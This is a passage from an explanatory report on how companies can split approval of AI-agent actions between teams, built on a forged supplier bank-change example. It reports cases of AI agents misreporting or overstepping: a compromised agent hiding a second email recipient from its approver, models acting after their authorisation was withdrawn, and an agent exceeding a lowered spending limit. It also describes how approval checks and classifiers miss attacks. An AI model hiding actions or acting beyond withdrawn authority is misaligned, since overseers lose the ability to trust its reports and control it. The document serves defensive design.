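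The second reviewer may now be Copilot, whose code review has been able to approve pull requests since September, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The feature is off by default. If an administrator turns it on, Copilot's approval counts towards the required number, though any new commit cancels it. Where only one approval is required, an engineer could have Copilot both write a change and approve it. The announcement mentions no exception for this case, so teams should test it before enabling the feature. Administrators can also limit which files Copilot may approve, and should exclude any that another team owns.

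A missing owner is more dangerous than a slow one if the software treats the lack of an owner as approval. On GitHub, anyone who can edit the project can approve changes to a path that has no owner. A small typing error can leave a path without one. SSW, a software consultancy, warns that if a team's name is on a line by itself, GitHub reads it as a file path, requests no review, and shows no warning in the pull request.

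GitLab automatically approves a rule that has no reachable owner, because nobody could satisfy it. A user's proposal, GitLab's *Approval Rules*, describes a company that automatically removes inactive accounts, which can leave a rule with no approvers and let unauthorised changes through. The same happens if the only eligible approver is the author of the change, so excluding people with a conflict of interest, which is meant to protect the file, then leaves it open to anyone. GitLab says that rules with zero owners are "still honored" where a project requires owner approval. That could mean that the rule blocks the change or that the automatic approval stands, so a company should check on a test project.

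For the supplier database, the router should hold any request that has no eligible approver and alert someone whose job is to find one. GitLab's *Code Owners* describes a similar option, a default owner who receives changes to all files that no other rule covers. The default owner should look for the right approver instead of approving unfamiliar changes to clear the queue.

### Owners who disagree

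Suppose the change of bank details also updates the company's tax software. Procurement calls the supplier and approves the change, but the tax team refuses because the tax number on the letter belongs to another company. The action needs both approvals, so the router holds it. The router should not update only the supplier database, because the two systems would then have different records of whom the company is paying. Procurement should also see the tax team's reason, which may be the best evidence yet that the letter is forged.

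If the teams still disagree, a manager who oversees both can decide that the tax team is being too strict about formatting, but procurement keeps its veto on the bank details.

Two people on the same team can also disagree. In ZenSearch, the first valid decision wins and later ones have no effect, so a hasty approval stands even if an informed colleague refuses a minute later. It is safer to assign each request to one person and let any colleague on the approving team cancel the approval until the change is made. If a requester tries again after a refusal, the router should send the request to the same approver with the refusal attached, so that the requester can't keep asking different people until one approves.

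### What the approver has to see

An approver can't judge "the invoice agent wants to update a supplier". The request for the clerk's change might look like this:

| Item | What procurement sees |
|---|---|
| Operation and target | Change the bank account of supplier 2208 in the live supplier database |
| Exact values | The old and new account numbers, both in full |
| Requester | The clerk's name and team |
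| Agent and its owner | Invoice agent, finance automation |
| Reason | "Supplier has changed banks", with the letter attached and marked as unverified |
| Can it be undone? | The record can; payments already sent may not come back |
| Recent changes | Telephone number changed six days ago |

Software outside the agent's control should fill in everything in the approval request except the reason, using the tool call and the company's records. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested what happens when the agent describes its own action. In one test case, a user asked a compromised agent to email a report to the user's boss. The agent added a hidden second recipient and left that recipient out of its description. All 15 language models acting as approvers approved the request when they saw the agent's description but refused it when they saw a card built from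 the actual call.

In tests with these models, the card raised the share of attacks caught from 30 to 98 percent. The models also refused 16 percent of harmless requests that resembled attacks, though the researchers attribute most of these refusals to placeholder text in their test material. The results show that the card contains what an approver needs, but no people took part in the tests, and staff may skim the card and miss information that a model would notice by reading it in full.

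### Tying the approval to one action

Some approval systems grant sets of permissions rather than approving single actions. Microsoft Entra's access packages, for example, bundle permissions such as group memberships and access to applications, and an agent, its sponsor or an administrator can request a package for the agent. Microsoft allows one to three approval stages, so a company could have finance automation approve first and procurement second. Microsoft's *Design Identity Governance Access Controls for Agents* leaves the approval chain to the company and advises settling it before deployment.

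The agent then has access until an end date. The sponsor gets a notice as the date approaches and can ask for an extension, which may need approval again. If the sponsor does nothing, access ends. This is a good way to handle granting access, but someone who approves six months of access to the supplier database hasn't seen any of the account numbers the agent will enter.

Even a request about a single call can be too vague. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of how people control agents, several products tie approval to the tool rather than the literal command. If procurement approves "change bank details" and the approval doesn't include the new account number, a compromised agent can enter a different one.

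European payment rules already deal with this problem. Kodathala and colleagues explain that the code a payer enters for a remote payment must be specific to one amount and payee. The payer must see both, and changing either one invalidates the code.

Kodathala and colleagues do the same for tool calls. Their software puts each call into a standard form and computes a digest from it, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the call changes. The approver's phone signs a message that commits to the digest. If h(a) is the digest of the call that the approver saw and h(b) is the digest of the call about to run, the action may go ahead only if

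h(a) = h(b).

The software that runs the action keeps the approved call and executes that copy, so the agent can't swap in another. But the phone doesn't display what it signs, so the approver still depends on another screen to show the call accurately. In these experiments, a trusted screen on the agent's computer did as well as a separate phone, though an attacker who controls that computer could defeat it.

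Many products lack this protection. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten systems for running agents and could test eight for changes after approval. In four of those, something could still alter the action after it was approved. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) found seventeen published security faults of this general kind in three agent products, all since fixed. In twelve, the approval didn't cover what the agent did, although nothing had changed in the meantime. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after something it was based on had changed, such as a script that had been rewritten.

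An expiry time on the approval limits the period in which those facts can change before the agent acts. Ten minutes is enough if the agent will update the account number immediately. A change that waits for an overnight batch needs longer, and there must be a way to stop it if procurement withdraws its approval before the batch runs.

Letting the agent route its own requests would be a mistake. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks whose instructions stated the authorisation rule, then changed whether the models were authorised partway through. Without a notice of the change, all five mostly finished the task anyway, even when they could have looked up their current authorisation. Timely notices prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma.

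A check by the receiving system worked better. In a set of coding tasks where the receiving system checked only the state of the files, those three better-performing models published all twelve changes whose approval had been withdrawn. The system accepted none of them when it also checked the approval. In eleven of twelve cases, the agents instead published to a test area for which they had separate permission. In a separate speed test, the added software took less than a thousandth of a second on average.

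The database must check that a single approval meets every condition. Suppose procurement approves a new account number, and then someone edits the supplier's record. Procurement reviews the edited record and approves again, but withdraws this newer approval when the supplier objects. Nobody withdraws the older one. A database that checks separately for a live approval and for a review of the current record will find both, and make a change that procurement has rejected. Santos-Grueiro's design avoids this by requiring all the evidence to come from the same approval. If approvals and supplier records are in different systems, the approval system issues a single-use reservation that expires, and the database uses it up in the same operation that changes the record.

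A failed attempt should use up the approval too, as it does in *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions. A call that appears to fail may have succeeded, as Zhou and Zhang point out, so repeating a payment could pay the supplier twice. Someone should check what happened to the first call before approving another. Having procurement approve the change again is irritating when the first attempt failed only because the database was busy.

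Some products also let the approver edit a request. If procurement corrects a digit in the account number, the edited request is a new call. It needs a new digest, another check against the agent's scope, and approval from any other owner involved.

### Harmless-looking steps

A fraudster can get past a careful approver by dividing one harmful action into several ordinary ones. In the supplier example, the fraudster sends a forged email on Monday asking to change the supplier's telephone number, and the invoice agent makes the change under a standing approval. The following week, the fraudster sends the forged letter with new bank details. When procurement rings the number on file to check the details, it reaches the fraudster instead of the supplier.

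The approver's screen should list recent changes to the same record, so that the verification desk can ring the number that was on file before the first change. A stricter company could end standing approvals for telephone number changes, or send every bank-detail change made within thirty days of a contact change to a second person in procurement.

The history has to be kept per supplier rather than per agent or conversation. Zhou and Zhang's Bounded Agents system keeps a record of each session and rejects forbidden combinations of actions. A record limited to one session would miss a change to the supplier's telephone number made last week or by another agent.

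Limits on amounts have the same weakness. Suppose payments to a supplier need approval once they total more than £10,000 in a day. Two agents each prepare a £6,000 payment at the same time, each finds that the company has paid nothing so far, and £12,000 goes out without approval. Zhou and Zhang propose checking the remaining amount and reserving part of it in one indivisible step. One agent then reserves £6,000, leaving £4,000, so the other agent's payment goes to an approver.

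### Emergencies

Either team can already stop the agent alone, so an emergency rule is only for cases where waiting does more harm than acting. For example, an operations agent might propose deleting old backups because the supplier database is about to run out of disk space. Procurement's on-call engineer can approve this alone, even if two people would normally have to agree. He should see the same details as in an ordinary request, including which backups the agent will delete. The approval covers only that deletion and expires within, say, half an hour. His manager reviews it the next working day.

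The requester shouldn't be able to declare the emergency, because a fraudster has good reason to call a request urgent. If nobody in procurement answers, the request can go to an incident manager whom the company has named in advance from outside both teams. Companies should also check who can bypass the approval rules. SSW points out that people with bypass permission on GitHub can merge changes despite the rules that protect a project. No agent should have that permission, and SSW advises limiting it to a short list of people.

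## Keeping the number of approvals within what people can judge

Procurement's verification desk can check one new account number properly, but under split approval other teams decide how many it has to check. Finance automation chooses when to release a new version of the invoice agent and how many invoices to give it, and other departments may connect their own agents to the supplier database. Those teams benefit when their agents work faster, but procurement has to do the reviewing, which it didn't plan and can't schedule.

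### The size of the load

Suppose a company runs 300 agents, and each takes 200 actions a day on other teams' systems. If 2 percent of those actions need an approval, the system owners receive

300 × 200 × 0.02 = 1,200 requests a day.

Reviewing 1,200 requests a day at three minutes each would take 60 hours. Someone reviewing for five hours a day could decide 100 requests, so the company would need twelve reviewers. If cautious system owners required approval for 5 percent of actions instead, it would need thirty.

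Standing approvals are the obvious way to reduce the number of requests people must review. If they cover 90 percent of the requests, reviewing the remaining 120 takes six hours at three minutes each.

Six hours is probably too low, because standing approvals remove the easy requests and leave the hard ones. Suppose the hardest tenth take 15 minutes each because somebody has to phone a supplier. For the overall average to be three minutes, the other 1,080 must take about 1 minute 40 seconds each. Covering all 1,080 with standing approvals saves 30 hours, but the remaining 120 requests still take 30 hours, so removing nine-tenths of the requests only halves the work.

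Requests also arrive unevenly. A desk that can decide 100 requests a day and receives 90 on an average day has room for only ten extra. If 160 arrive on a month-end day, 60 are left over, and clearing them takes six working days, which will include at least one Tuesday payment run.

### Approval by people outside the team

The best-known evidence against outside approval predates AI agents. DORA's *State of DevOps 2019*, a survey from a research programme on software delivery, found that respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers at delivering software if their companies required a senior manager or an external body, such as a change advisory board, to approve significant changes. It found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. More approvals were associated with larger, less frequent releases, which tended to fail more often.

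A survey can't show whether the failures or the approval board came first. DORA notes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so some of the low performers may have had failed releases before they set up a board.

DORA accepts that no individual should control a whole process. It recommends automatic limits on what any change can do and review by a colleague on the same team, which may be roughly what Amazon's added peer review amounts to. That advice doesn't carry over well to a supplier's bank details, because a colleague in finance automation knows no more about the supplier than the agent's developer does. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* objects to boards partly because people far removed from a change might not understand its implications. Here the verification desk is the team close to the facts, so this objection favours asking the desk, though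 the warning about delay still applies.

For *Implementing technology change*, the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, used questionnaires and analysed records of more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made to live systems in 2019. Change advisory boards approved over 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and in some firms the board rejected nothing all year. Major changes caused incidents 3.8 percent of the time, compared with 1.6 percent for all changes.

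Those failure rates don't show that boards do harm, since major changes are harder and the firms themselves blamed complexity. A high approval rate may also mean that teams fix bad proposals before the meeting. But a board that never refuses anything has not shown that it can, and the FCA suggests that many boards act more to coordinate changes than to check their quality. This is the closest available evidence on cross-team approval, but the comparison is limited because a board typically considers a release as a whole and need not own any of the systems affected.

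Sending every change to the board seems to be a large part of the problem. *The New Change Management*, from the analyst firm Forrester, reports a strong correlation between effective change management and system availability. It found no correlation between referring all changes to a board, whatever their risk, and either availability or the rate of failed changes.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2023* (2023) associates faster code reviews with 50 percent higher software delivery performance. Harvey's summary of DORA's 2025 research, *DORA 2025* (2025), reports that AI improved throughput but often reduced stability. *Balancing AI tensions*, by Baolin and Harvey, draws on 1,110 comments from Google software engineers and describes how an author can produce a huge change quickly with AI while the reviewer still has to check every line. Procurement faces the same shift of work from the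 person running the AI to the person checking it. None of these findings isolates the effect of approval by another team.

### What people do when requests pile up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of such a shift, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output, counted in merged pull requests, within twelve months. Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests to 44.3. Total volume grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

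The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People handled most of the extra work by approving without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three reviews a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the rate of follow-up fixes. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading, but these measures miss many defects, and a bad line of code is much easier to reverse than a payment to a thief. The figures also don't separate reviewers on the code author's team from reviewers elsewhere, so they are only indirect evidence about cross-team approval.

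Other companies show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests in 224 organisations. Throughout the period, humans other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests written without AI. For people running fleets of agents, the rate dropped below 30 percent, or to about 40 percent when the researchers counted only a fixed set of active projects. But this group's rate was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before agentic tools came into use, so some of these developers evidently already worked without much review.

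Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people who approve their own coding agent's actions accept 97 percent of permission prompts. The company's earlier figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, was 93 percent. The high rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are harmless. When the agent presents a whole plan, the same users reject 39 percent. They may have stronger opinions about plans, but they also seem to read requests that are worth reading.

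Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had already described this habit as "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

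The exact numbers may not be reliable. The testers had none of their own work at stake, and the ones who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers to begin with. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with its own automatic check. The testers approved actions on the requester's side, whereas a system owner has more to lose from a bad change and less context for judging it. We don't know how those differences would balance out at a verification desk. Still, a company shouldn't assume its own approvers do well until it has tested them.

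### Sorting requests by damage and reversibility

The first way to reduce the number of approvals is to not ask people about operations that hardly matter. Procurement can sort each operation by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it.

| | Small damage | Great damage |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Correct a postcode: software decides, and a person checks a sample later | Change the payment terms of 400 suppliers: a person approves the list and keeps a copy of the old values |
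| **Hard to undo** | Send a supplier a routine reminder: a standing approval with a daily limit | Change a bank account: a person phones the supplier every time |

ZenSearch's platform does this kind of sorting by giving each tool a risk tier. Unless a team sets another threshold, the platform asks for approval to use tools in the third tier or above. It puts tools it doesn't recognise in the fourth tier, so new tools start with a human check. In its documentation, ZenSearch also advises teams to require approval only for the specific action that needs it, because requiring approval for the agent's whole run stops it from doing ordinary research.

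A tool's risk tier doesn't account for the values in a particular call. People also tend to lower tiers over time, since everyone with a slow queue has a reason to call the work low-risk. Procurement should therefore own the list of tiers for its database, and anyone who lowers a tier should record why.

Ownership can serve as a rough way to decide which actions a person reviews. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the driverless-car company Nuro describes a prototype that sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine 90 percent and passed anything sensitive to a person. He now uses Anthropic's automatic check for all his coding, but goes back to reviewing by hand when the agent's work touches other teams. This is a customer's account on the vendor's own site, and it is evidence that one company found approving 90 percent of actions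 automatically workable, but not that doing so was safe.

### Rules in software, and batches

For many requests, software can make the same decision a person in procurement would. A rule might accept a supplier's new address if it matches the official company register and the supplier's bank details haven't changed in the past thirty days. The system owner has to write the rule, because the agent's team doesn't know which facts matter.

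Such rules fail when the data behind them is wrong, or when somebody learns the threshold. If the software accepts corrections below £500, a fraudster will ask for £499. Rules also stay in force after the reasons for them no longer apply, so Procurement should put an expiry date on each one. It should also make the software pass a request to a person when a source such as the company register is unavailable.

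A language model can assess requests that are too varied for fixed rules. In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. In a separate test, the safety company Apollo Research planted synthetic attacks in records of coding work. The classifier missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

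That kind of classifier also checks for the wrong thing in the supplier example. It flags actions that appear destructive or depart from what the user wanted, but the clerk deceived by the forged letter wants the new account number in the database, and entering it isn't destructive.

Batching also saves time, because a reviewer who sees thirty address changes together can compare them with the register in one sitting instead of opening thirty separate messages. But an "approve all" button can let one bad change through with twenty-nine good ones, so each item needs its own decision, with unusual items at the top of the list. A change that a payment depends on should not wait for a batch to fill. Batches should also stay small. There is similar evidence from software releases: in the FCA's sample, firms that made smaller and more frequent releases had more success with their changes.

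### Standing approvals

Limits on a standing approval have to work together. Suppose the payments team lets the invoice agent correct a prepared payment by up to £50 without asking, up to twenty times a day for ninety days. Each correction is trivial. The most that could go astray is

£50 × 20 × 90 = £90,000.

A further limit of £2,000 in total would bring this down to an amount the company could bear. The count should cover every agent that uses the approval.

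Each limit has its own weakness. A cap on amount encourages people to split one large correction into several small ones. A cap on rate does little to stop someone patient, and it sends ordinary requests back to the desk on the busiest day of the month, when the desk has the least time for them. Short durations create a queue of renewals. A system owner with 200 standing approvals that each last ninety days has to renew about three every working day, and will soon do so without reading them.

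Only the system owner should be able to write a standing approval for its system. The agent's team can propose one, with evidence on how often the team expects to use it and how often the agent has made mistakes in that kind of work. Preferably, someone above the review desk signs it, because the desk's staff, who know the most about the requests, also gain the most from having fewer to review. In the supplier example, the desk would advise and the head of procurement operations would sign.

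Withdrawing a standing approval should be easier than granting one. Anyone on the approving team can end it immediately, for any reason, and the withdrawal must also apply to calls that are already waiting. The agent owner can get the same result by narrowing the agent's scope. Restoring the approval takes a new signature. The approval should also lapse when finance automation changes the agent's model or gives it a new tool, because the record of past mistakes then describes a different agent.

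Standing approvals can undo split approval without anyone intending it. Anthropic found that 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules named an interpreter such as Python, which in practice can run almost anything. Those users were exempting their own agents, but a procurement officer with 300 requests waiting feels the same temptation. She might approve "routine updates to supplier records", and if the database treats the bank field as part of the record, the agent can change a supplier's bank details without further approval.

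The wording may also let the agent decide what counts as routine. If the class depends on a reason code that the agent fills in, a deceived agent can put a fraudulent change into that class. Classes should depend on things the database can check for itself, such as the field, the amount and the date of the last change.

If procurement grants enough standing approvals, even narrow ones, finance automation's scope becomes the only limit that anybody actively maintains, although the records still show procurement's consent to every change. To see how far this has gone, procurement can measure the share of each kind of change that one of its own people looked at beforehand. If that share is 2 percent for a field that is supposed to need approval, procurement should either narrow the standing approvals or admit that it no longer controls the field.

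It should also check a random sample of the changes that the approvals let through. Twenty is too few, because if 1 percent of the changes are bad, a sample of that size has only an 18 percent chance of containing one (1 − 0.99²⁰). A sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance. Some of the sample can go to the desk before the changes take effect, since people at the desk who see only strange requests may forget what a normal one looks like. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping a proportion of decisions for people so that they stay engaged and keep the skills to judge them.

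### A limit on each reviewer

When all this still leaves too many requests, the company has to limit each reviewer's load. Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum sustainable load per reviewer for each risk tier and time period. When requests exceed that load, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

Nobody has established what the limit should be. The fall after 50 prompts in Anthropic's experiment is not a basis for setting one, because the testers did badly from the start and their prompts were very different from a phone call to a supplier. A company can start by calculating how many approvals a person has time for. If a bank-detail change takes 15 minutes and a person can concentrate on such work for four hours a day, the limit is 16 changes a day. The company can lower it if tests show that people miss more towards the end of the day.

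A cap on approvals causes trouble if it only makes requests wait somewhere else. Agent owners may mark their requests urgent to get ahead, and managers may assign approvals to staff who have never called a supplier. Holding requests also triggers the router's usual fallbacks for an absent approver, so the software should treat an approver who has reached the cap as busy, not unavailable.

It would be better to divide the limited review time among the teams that use it, so that each team bears the delays its own agent causes. Finance automation might get forty of procurement's reviews a week. If its agent sends needless requests, its useful ones wait, which gives the team a reason to fix the agent. The team could ask for a larger share before month-end, which would give procurement a warning of the extra requests that it doesn't otherwise get. A genuine fraud alert shouldn't count against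 any team's share.

### Testing whether anyone is reviewing

Approval records look much the same whether the approver phoned the supplier to check or clicked a button without checking anything. Reid and colleagues list several measures that can distinguish the two, including time per decision, the age of the queue and how often reviewers catch errors that testers have planted. Each can mislead a manager who looks at that measure alone.

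| Measure | Possible warning | Possible innocent reason | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | A bank change approved in 40 seconds | The desk phoned before opening the request | Compare with the phone records |
| Refusal rate | No refusals for three months | Earlier checks removed the bad requests | Plant some bad requests |
| Age of the queue | A request has waited three days | The supplier hasn't returned the call | Record time waiting for staff separately |
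| Planted errors caught | A fall from nine in ten to six in ten | The new errors were harder | Repeat some old ones in a new form |

Review times should be broken down by hour and by person, because an average could hide that the desk takes five minutes over most requests but ten seconds over those that arrive after four o'clock. For the queue, how long the oldest request has waited matters more than the typical wait. It also helps to measure waiting time and review time separately. In LinearB's *AI in software development*, based on 8.1 million pull requests, those from AI agents waited 17.6 hours before review began, against 3.4 hours for unassisted work, but were then reviewed faster. LinearB sells tools for measuring such work, but the distinction is useful anywhere, because a single total can't separate a staffing problem from a possible lack of care.

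These measures become unreliable when managers turn them into targets. Staff will refuse good requests to meet a required refusal rate of 5 percent, and if they must spend three minutes on each decision, they will leave the screen open until the time is up.

Planting errors is the most direct test. A tester sends the desk a change for an invented supplier, with one flaw that a proper check would reveal. Either the phone number on file reaches a test line, where the person who answers denies having changed banks, or the old account number doesn't match. The database must refuse the change even if the desk approves it. Anthropic's experiment had this protection, since the vendor changed only the text on the screen and no dangerous command could run.

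The tester should come from outside both teams, perhaps from internal audit. Staff should know that the tests happen but not when. If an approver misses one, whoever follows up should ask about workload before asking about the person. Otherwise colleagues will warn each other as soon as a test appears.

If about one request in every hundred is planted, a desk that gets 120 requests a day would see around 24 planted ones in a month of 20 working days. That is enough to notice a collapse in the share staff catch, but not a small decline. If they catch 18 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 97 percent. The result may also overstate how well they catch real forgeries, because those are probably much rarer than planted ones, and people look harder for what they have recently found.

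Reid and colleagues suggest a comparison that separates overload from lack of skill. Reviewers judge difficult past cases with enough time and resources, and the company compares the results with what the same system catches under its normal load. If the desk finds nearly everything in a quiet hour but misses a third on a busy afternoon, it needs fewer requests, because more training won't help.

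## Settling who answers when an action causes harm

Even a verification desk with enough time will sometimes approve a forged change. Suppose the invoice agent has entered a thief's account number and Tuesday's payment run has sent £20,000 to it. The company has to find out which step caused the loss, who authorised that step, and who must put it right. Different people may be responsible for each part. The loss may have started with a telephone number that the agent changed the week before, while procurement authorised the new account number. The accounts team has to pay the real supplier whoever was at fault.

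### Cause, authority and repair

Reid and colleagues describe three reasons an organisation can fail to find the cause of a harm when several agents were involved. The record may have gaps, it may be complete but leave unclear which step was decisive, or there may have been no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better record-keeping helps with the first two problems but not the third. For example, in the fraud where a thief changes a supplier's telephone number before its bank details, the thief may still get the money even though the agents and the verification desk all follow the rules.

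Investigators may also know which agent was at fault but be unable to trace it to an accountable person or organisation. Reid and colleagues call this "principal attribution failure". One cause is shared credentials. If the invoice agent and two old scripts all log in to the supplier database as "finance-service", the database's log can't show which of them changed the account. Another cause is an agent that serves many users. If forty clerks use the invoice agent, the company won't know which of them asked for the change unless it logs the requester for every task. The third cause is an identity with no accountable person linked to it, such as an agent with its own login but no owner in the registry.

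Each cause needs its own fix. Giving the agent its own login solves the problem of shared credentials, but it doesn't identify the clerk or the owner. Reid and colleagues say that mature standards already exist for fixing all three, so a company that still has these problems can't blame the technology.

Repair shouldn't wait for the investigation. Accounts staff ask the bank to recall the payment, which is most likely to work in the first few hours, and pay the real supplier by hand. Procurement restores the old account number and looks for other changes the agent made. Finance automation suspends the agent if it may have been the cause. The company can assign these jobs in advance to whoever can do them, and decide later whose budget covers the loss.

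### The evidence record

Six items will answer most questions about an action. The entries here are for the clerk's request.

| What to keep | Supplier example | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Requester and delegation chain | The clerk, through the invoice agent | Who asked, and whether a stranger's email started the request |
| Agent version and scope | Release 31 of the agent, version 6 of the scope policy | Whether the agent stayed within its limits |
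| Grant | Change bank details with approval, until 31 March | Whether procurement had opened this operation to the agent |
| Approver | A named officer on the verification desk, Tuesday, 9:25 | Who allowed the change |
| What the approver saw | A copy of the screen, with the list of recent changes | Whether the approver could have known |
| What the database executed | Old and new values, time, approval number | Whether the action matched the approval |

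The company should record which model the agent used as well as the agent's name, because finance automation may have changed the model between the action and the investigation. It should also keep a copy of the approver's screen, because a link to the supplier's entry would show only the current version, which may no longer include the warning that was there on Tuesday. The last item should come from the database, since the agent's account of what it did may be wrong.

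Both teams should be able to read the record, but neither should be able to edit it. The company also has to keep the record long enough to cover late complaints. A supplier on 30-day terms may not complain until a month or two after the money went astray, so logs deleted after 30 days will often be gone when somebody needs them.

Even with such a record, legal responsibility can remain unclear. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current agent protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether somebody validly granted the authority. They have a reason to stress this "legal attribution gap", because they propose their own registration system to close it, but the distinction is sound. For example, a log might show that a purchasing analyst approved the change even though the company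 never gave analysts that power. A table of decision rights like the one given earlier fills most of the gap within one company, but a contract or a court has to fill it between companies.

### Four versions of the supplier example

**The agent exceeded its scope.** A new version of the invoice agent releases a £20,000 payment for an invoice that the company has already paid. The record shows that the scope policy allowed the agent to prepare payments but not release them, and that the new version went out without the software that checks calls against the policy. Finance automation is responsible for that failure. The payments team may share the responsibility if its grant covered both preparing and releasing payments, because it would then have given the agent access to an operation that nobody had requested. The clerk who asked the agent to prepare the payment did nothing wrong.

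**The approver was misled.** The agent had already changed the supplier's phone number, so the verification desk's call reached the fraudster. The approval screen didn't list that change because the software behind it had stopped reading the supplier's history. The officer checked the request properly with the information she had. The team that runs the approval screen answers for the failure, even though it never handled the request.

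**The approver erred.** This case is the same as the last, except that the screen did list the change of telephone number and the officer rang the new number anyway. An investigator can tell the two cases apart only by checking the saved copy of the screen. Procurement answers for the failed check. Whether the officer should face any consequences is a separate matter. If 160 requests arrived that day at a desk that can handle 100, the manager who let them pile up is also partly responsible.

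**The agent has no current owner.** The contractor who built it has left, but the registry still lists him. When the agent starts entering wrong account numbers, procurement can block it at the supplier database, but nobody can explain what it is doing or what else it has changed. The company needs a default rule, and a reasonable one is that the teams that admitted the agent answer for it until another team accepts ownership. Procurement also answers for leaving its access grant open to an agent with no current owner. Without a default, whoever discovers the problem tends to be left with the work and the cost, which discourages people from looking.

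### Whether two signatures leave nobody responsible

A sceptic could object that split approval makes it harder to settle who answers for harm. When the money disappears, finance automation can point out that procurement approved the change, and procurement can point out that the request came from an agent working within its scope. With one approver, at least everyone would know whom to ask. The dispute over whether the agent or an engineer's permissions caused Amazon's Kiro outage shows how easily people can use one contributing cause to excuse another.

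Reid and colleagues suggest attaching accountability to roles the organisation assigns in advance, such as system owners and approval authorities, so that it doesn't depend entirely on finding one decisive actor afterwards. If nobody rang the supplier, procurement can't use finance automation's consent as a defence, because that consent covered only the agent.

This works only if the duties are specific. "Ring the number that was on file before any change in the last thirty days" is much better than "Review the request", which is too vague for anyone to show that a person failed to do it. The person with the duty also needs the time to carry it out and the power to refuse, or the company has only chosen in advance whom to blame.

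Some losses will still occur when everyone has done their job. For example, the supplier's own bookkeeper may be part of the fraud and confirm the new account number over the phone. The objection is right that no one in the company is at fault in such a case, but someone still has to absorb the loss and decide whether the checks need changing. A manager over both teams is the natural person to name.

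How a company divides losses also affects whether people do their duties. Suppose one bank-change letter in 250 is forged, each forgery would cost £20,000, and a phone call that takes £10 of staff time would catch it. Each call then prevents an average loss of £80 (20,000 ÷ 250). If procurement's budget bears only a tenth of any loss, the call saves procurement £8 and costs it £10, so procurement saves money by skipping it. Procurement has to bear at least an eighth of the loss (10 ÷ 80) for the call to cover its cost. Charging procurement for every loss would also be a mistake, because it would have good reason to refuse the agent altogether. Charging the team whose duty failed avoids both problems.

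### Three tiers of governance

All of this assumes a manager who can settle disputes between the two teams, but teams at different companies have no such manager. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the least governance that the interacting agents share. Under "singular governance", one organisation governs every agent. Under "federated governance", several organisations follow agreed rules, which they may write themselves or accept from a platform. In "open environments", no shared authority governs the agents.

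They use "organisation" broadly enough to include a single team. Finance automation and procurement are therefore already a little like two members of a federation, but the two teams share a manager, a staff directory and logs that a single investigator can read. If the company hires a bookkeeping firm whose own agent works on the company's supplier database, the agent owner and the system owner no longer share these.

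| Control | One organisation | Several under agreed rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the agent's owner | Look in the company's registry | Use a shared identity system, if the members maintain one | Possible only if the owner has identified the agent |
| Reconstructing events | One investigator reads both sides' logs | Each side supplies its own records under the agreement | The system owner may have only its own logs |
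| Stopping the agent | Suspend it everywhere | Block it at the system; ask its owner or the platform to suspend it | Block it, though it may return under another identity |
| Reversing the action | Restore the data or cancel the order | Needs the other side's cooperation | May be impossible |
| Settling a dispute | A common manager decides | Use the agreed procedure, then a court | Go to a court or regulator, if anyone can find the responsible party |

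Reid and colleagues use the term "broken attribution chain" for cases where investigators can't join the records on the two sides of an organisational boundary. They recommend a shared identity system, a log that reveals tampering, and a signature from each participant on the record of its own agents' actions. The signature commits the participant to one version of events, though it doesn't prove that an action took place. If the bookkeeping firm's signed record shows one account number and the company's database shows another, the two sides at least know which discrepancy to investigate.

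Reversing an action is also harder. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its procurement agent to spend $20,000 on servers, realises it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. A manager could cancel the order if both sides belonged to one company, but here the seller is a separate company, so the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. The buyer could have prevented the mistake by making the agent check its authority again before committing. A cooling-off period would also have helped, but the marketplace's rules would have to provide for one.

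In an open environment, nobody has the authority to issue identities to every agent, so an agent that behaves badly can come back under a new identity. Reid and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social network for agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind them.

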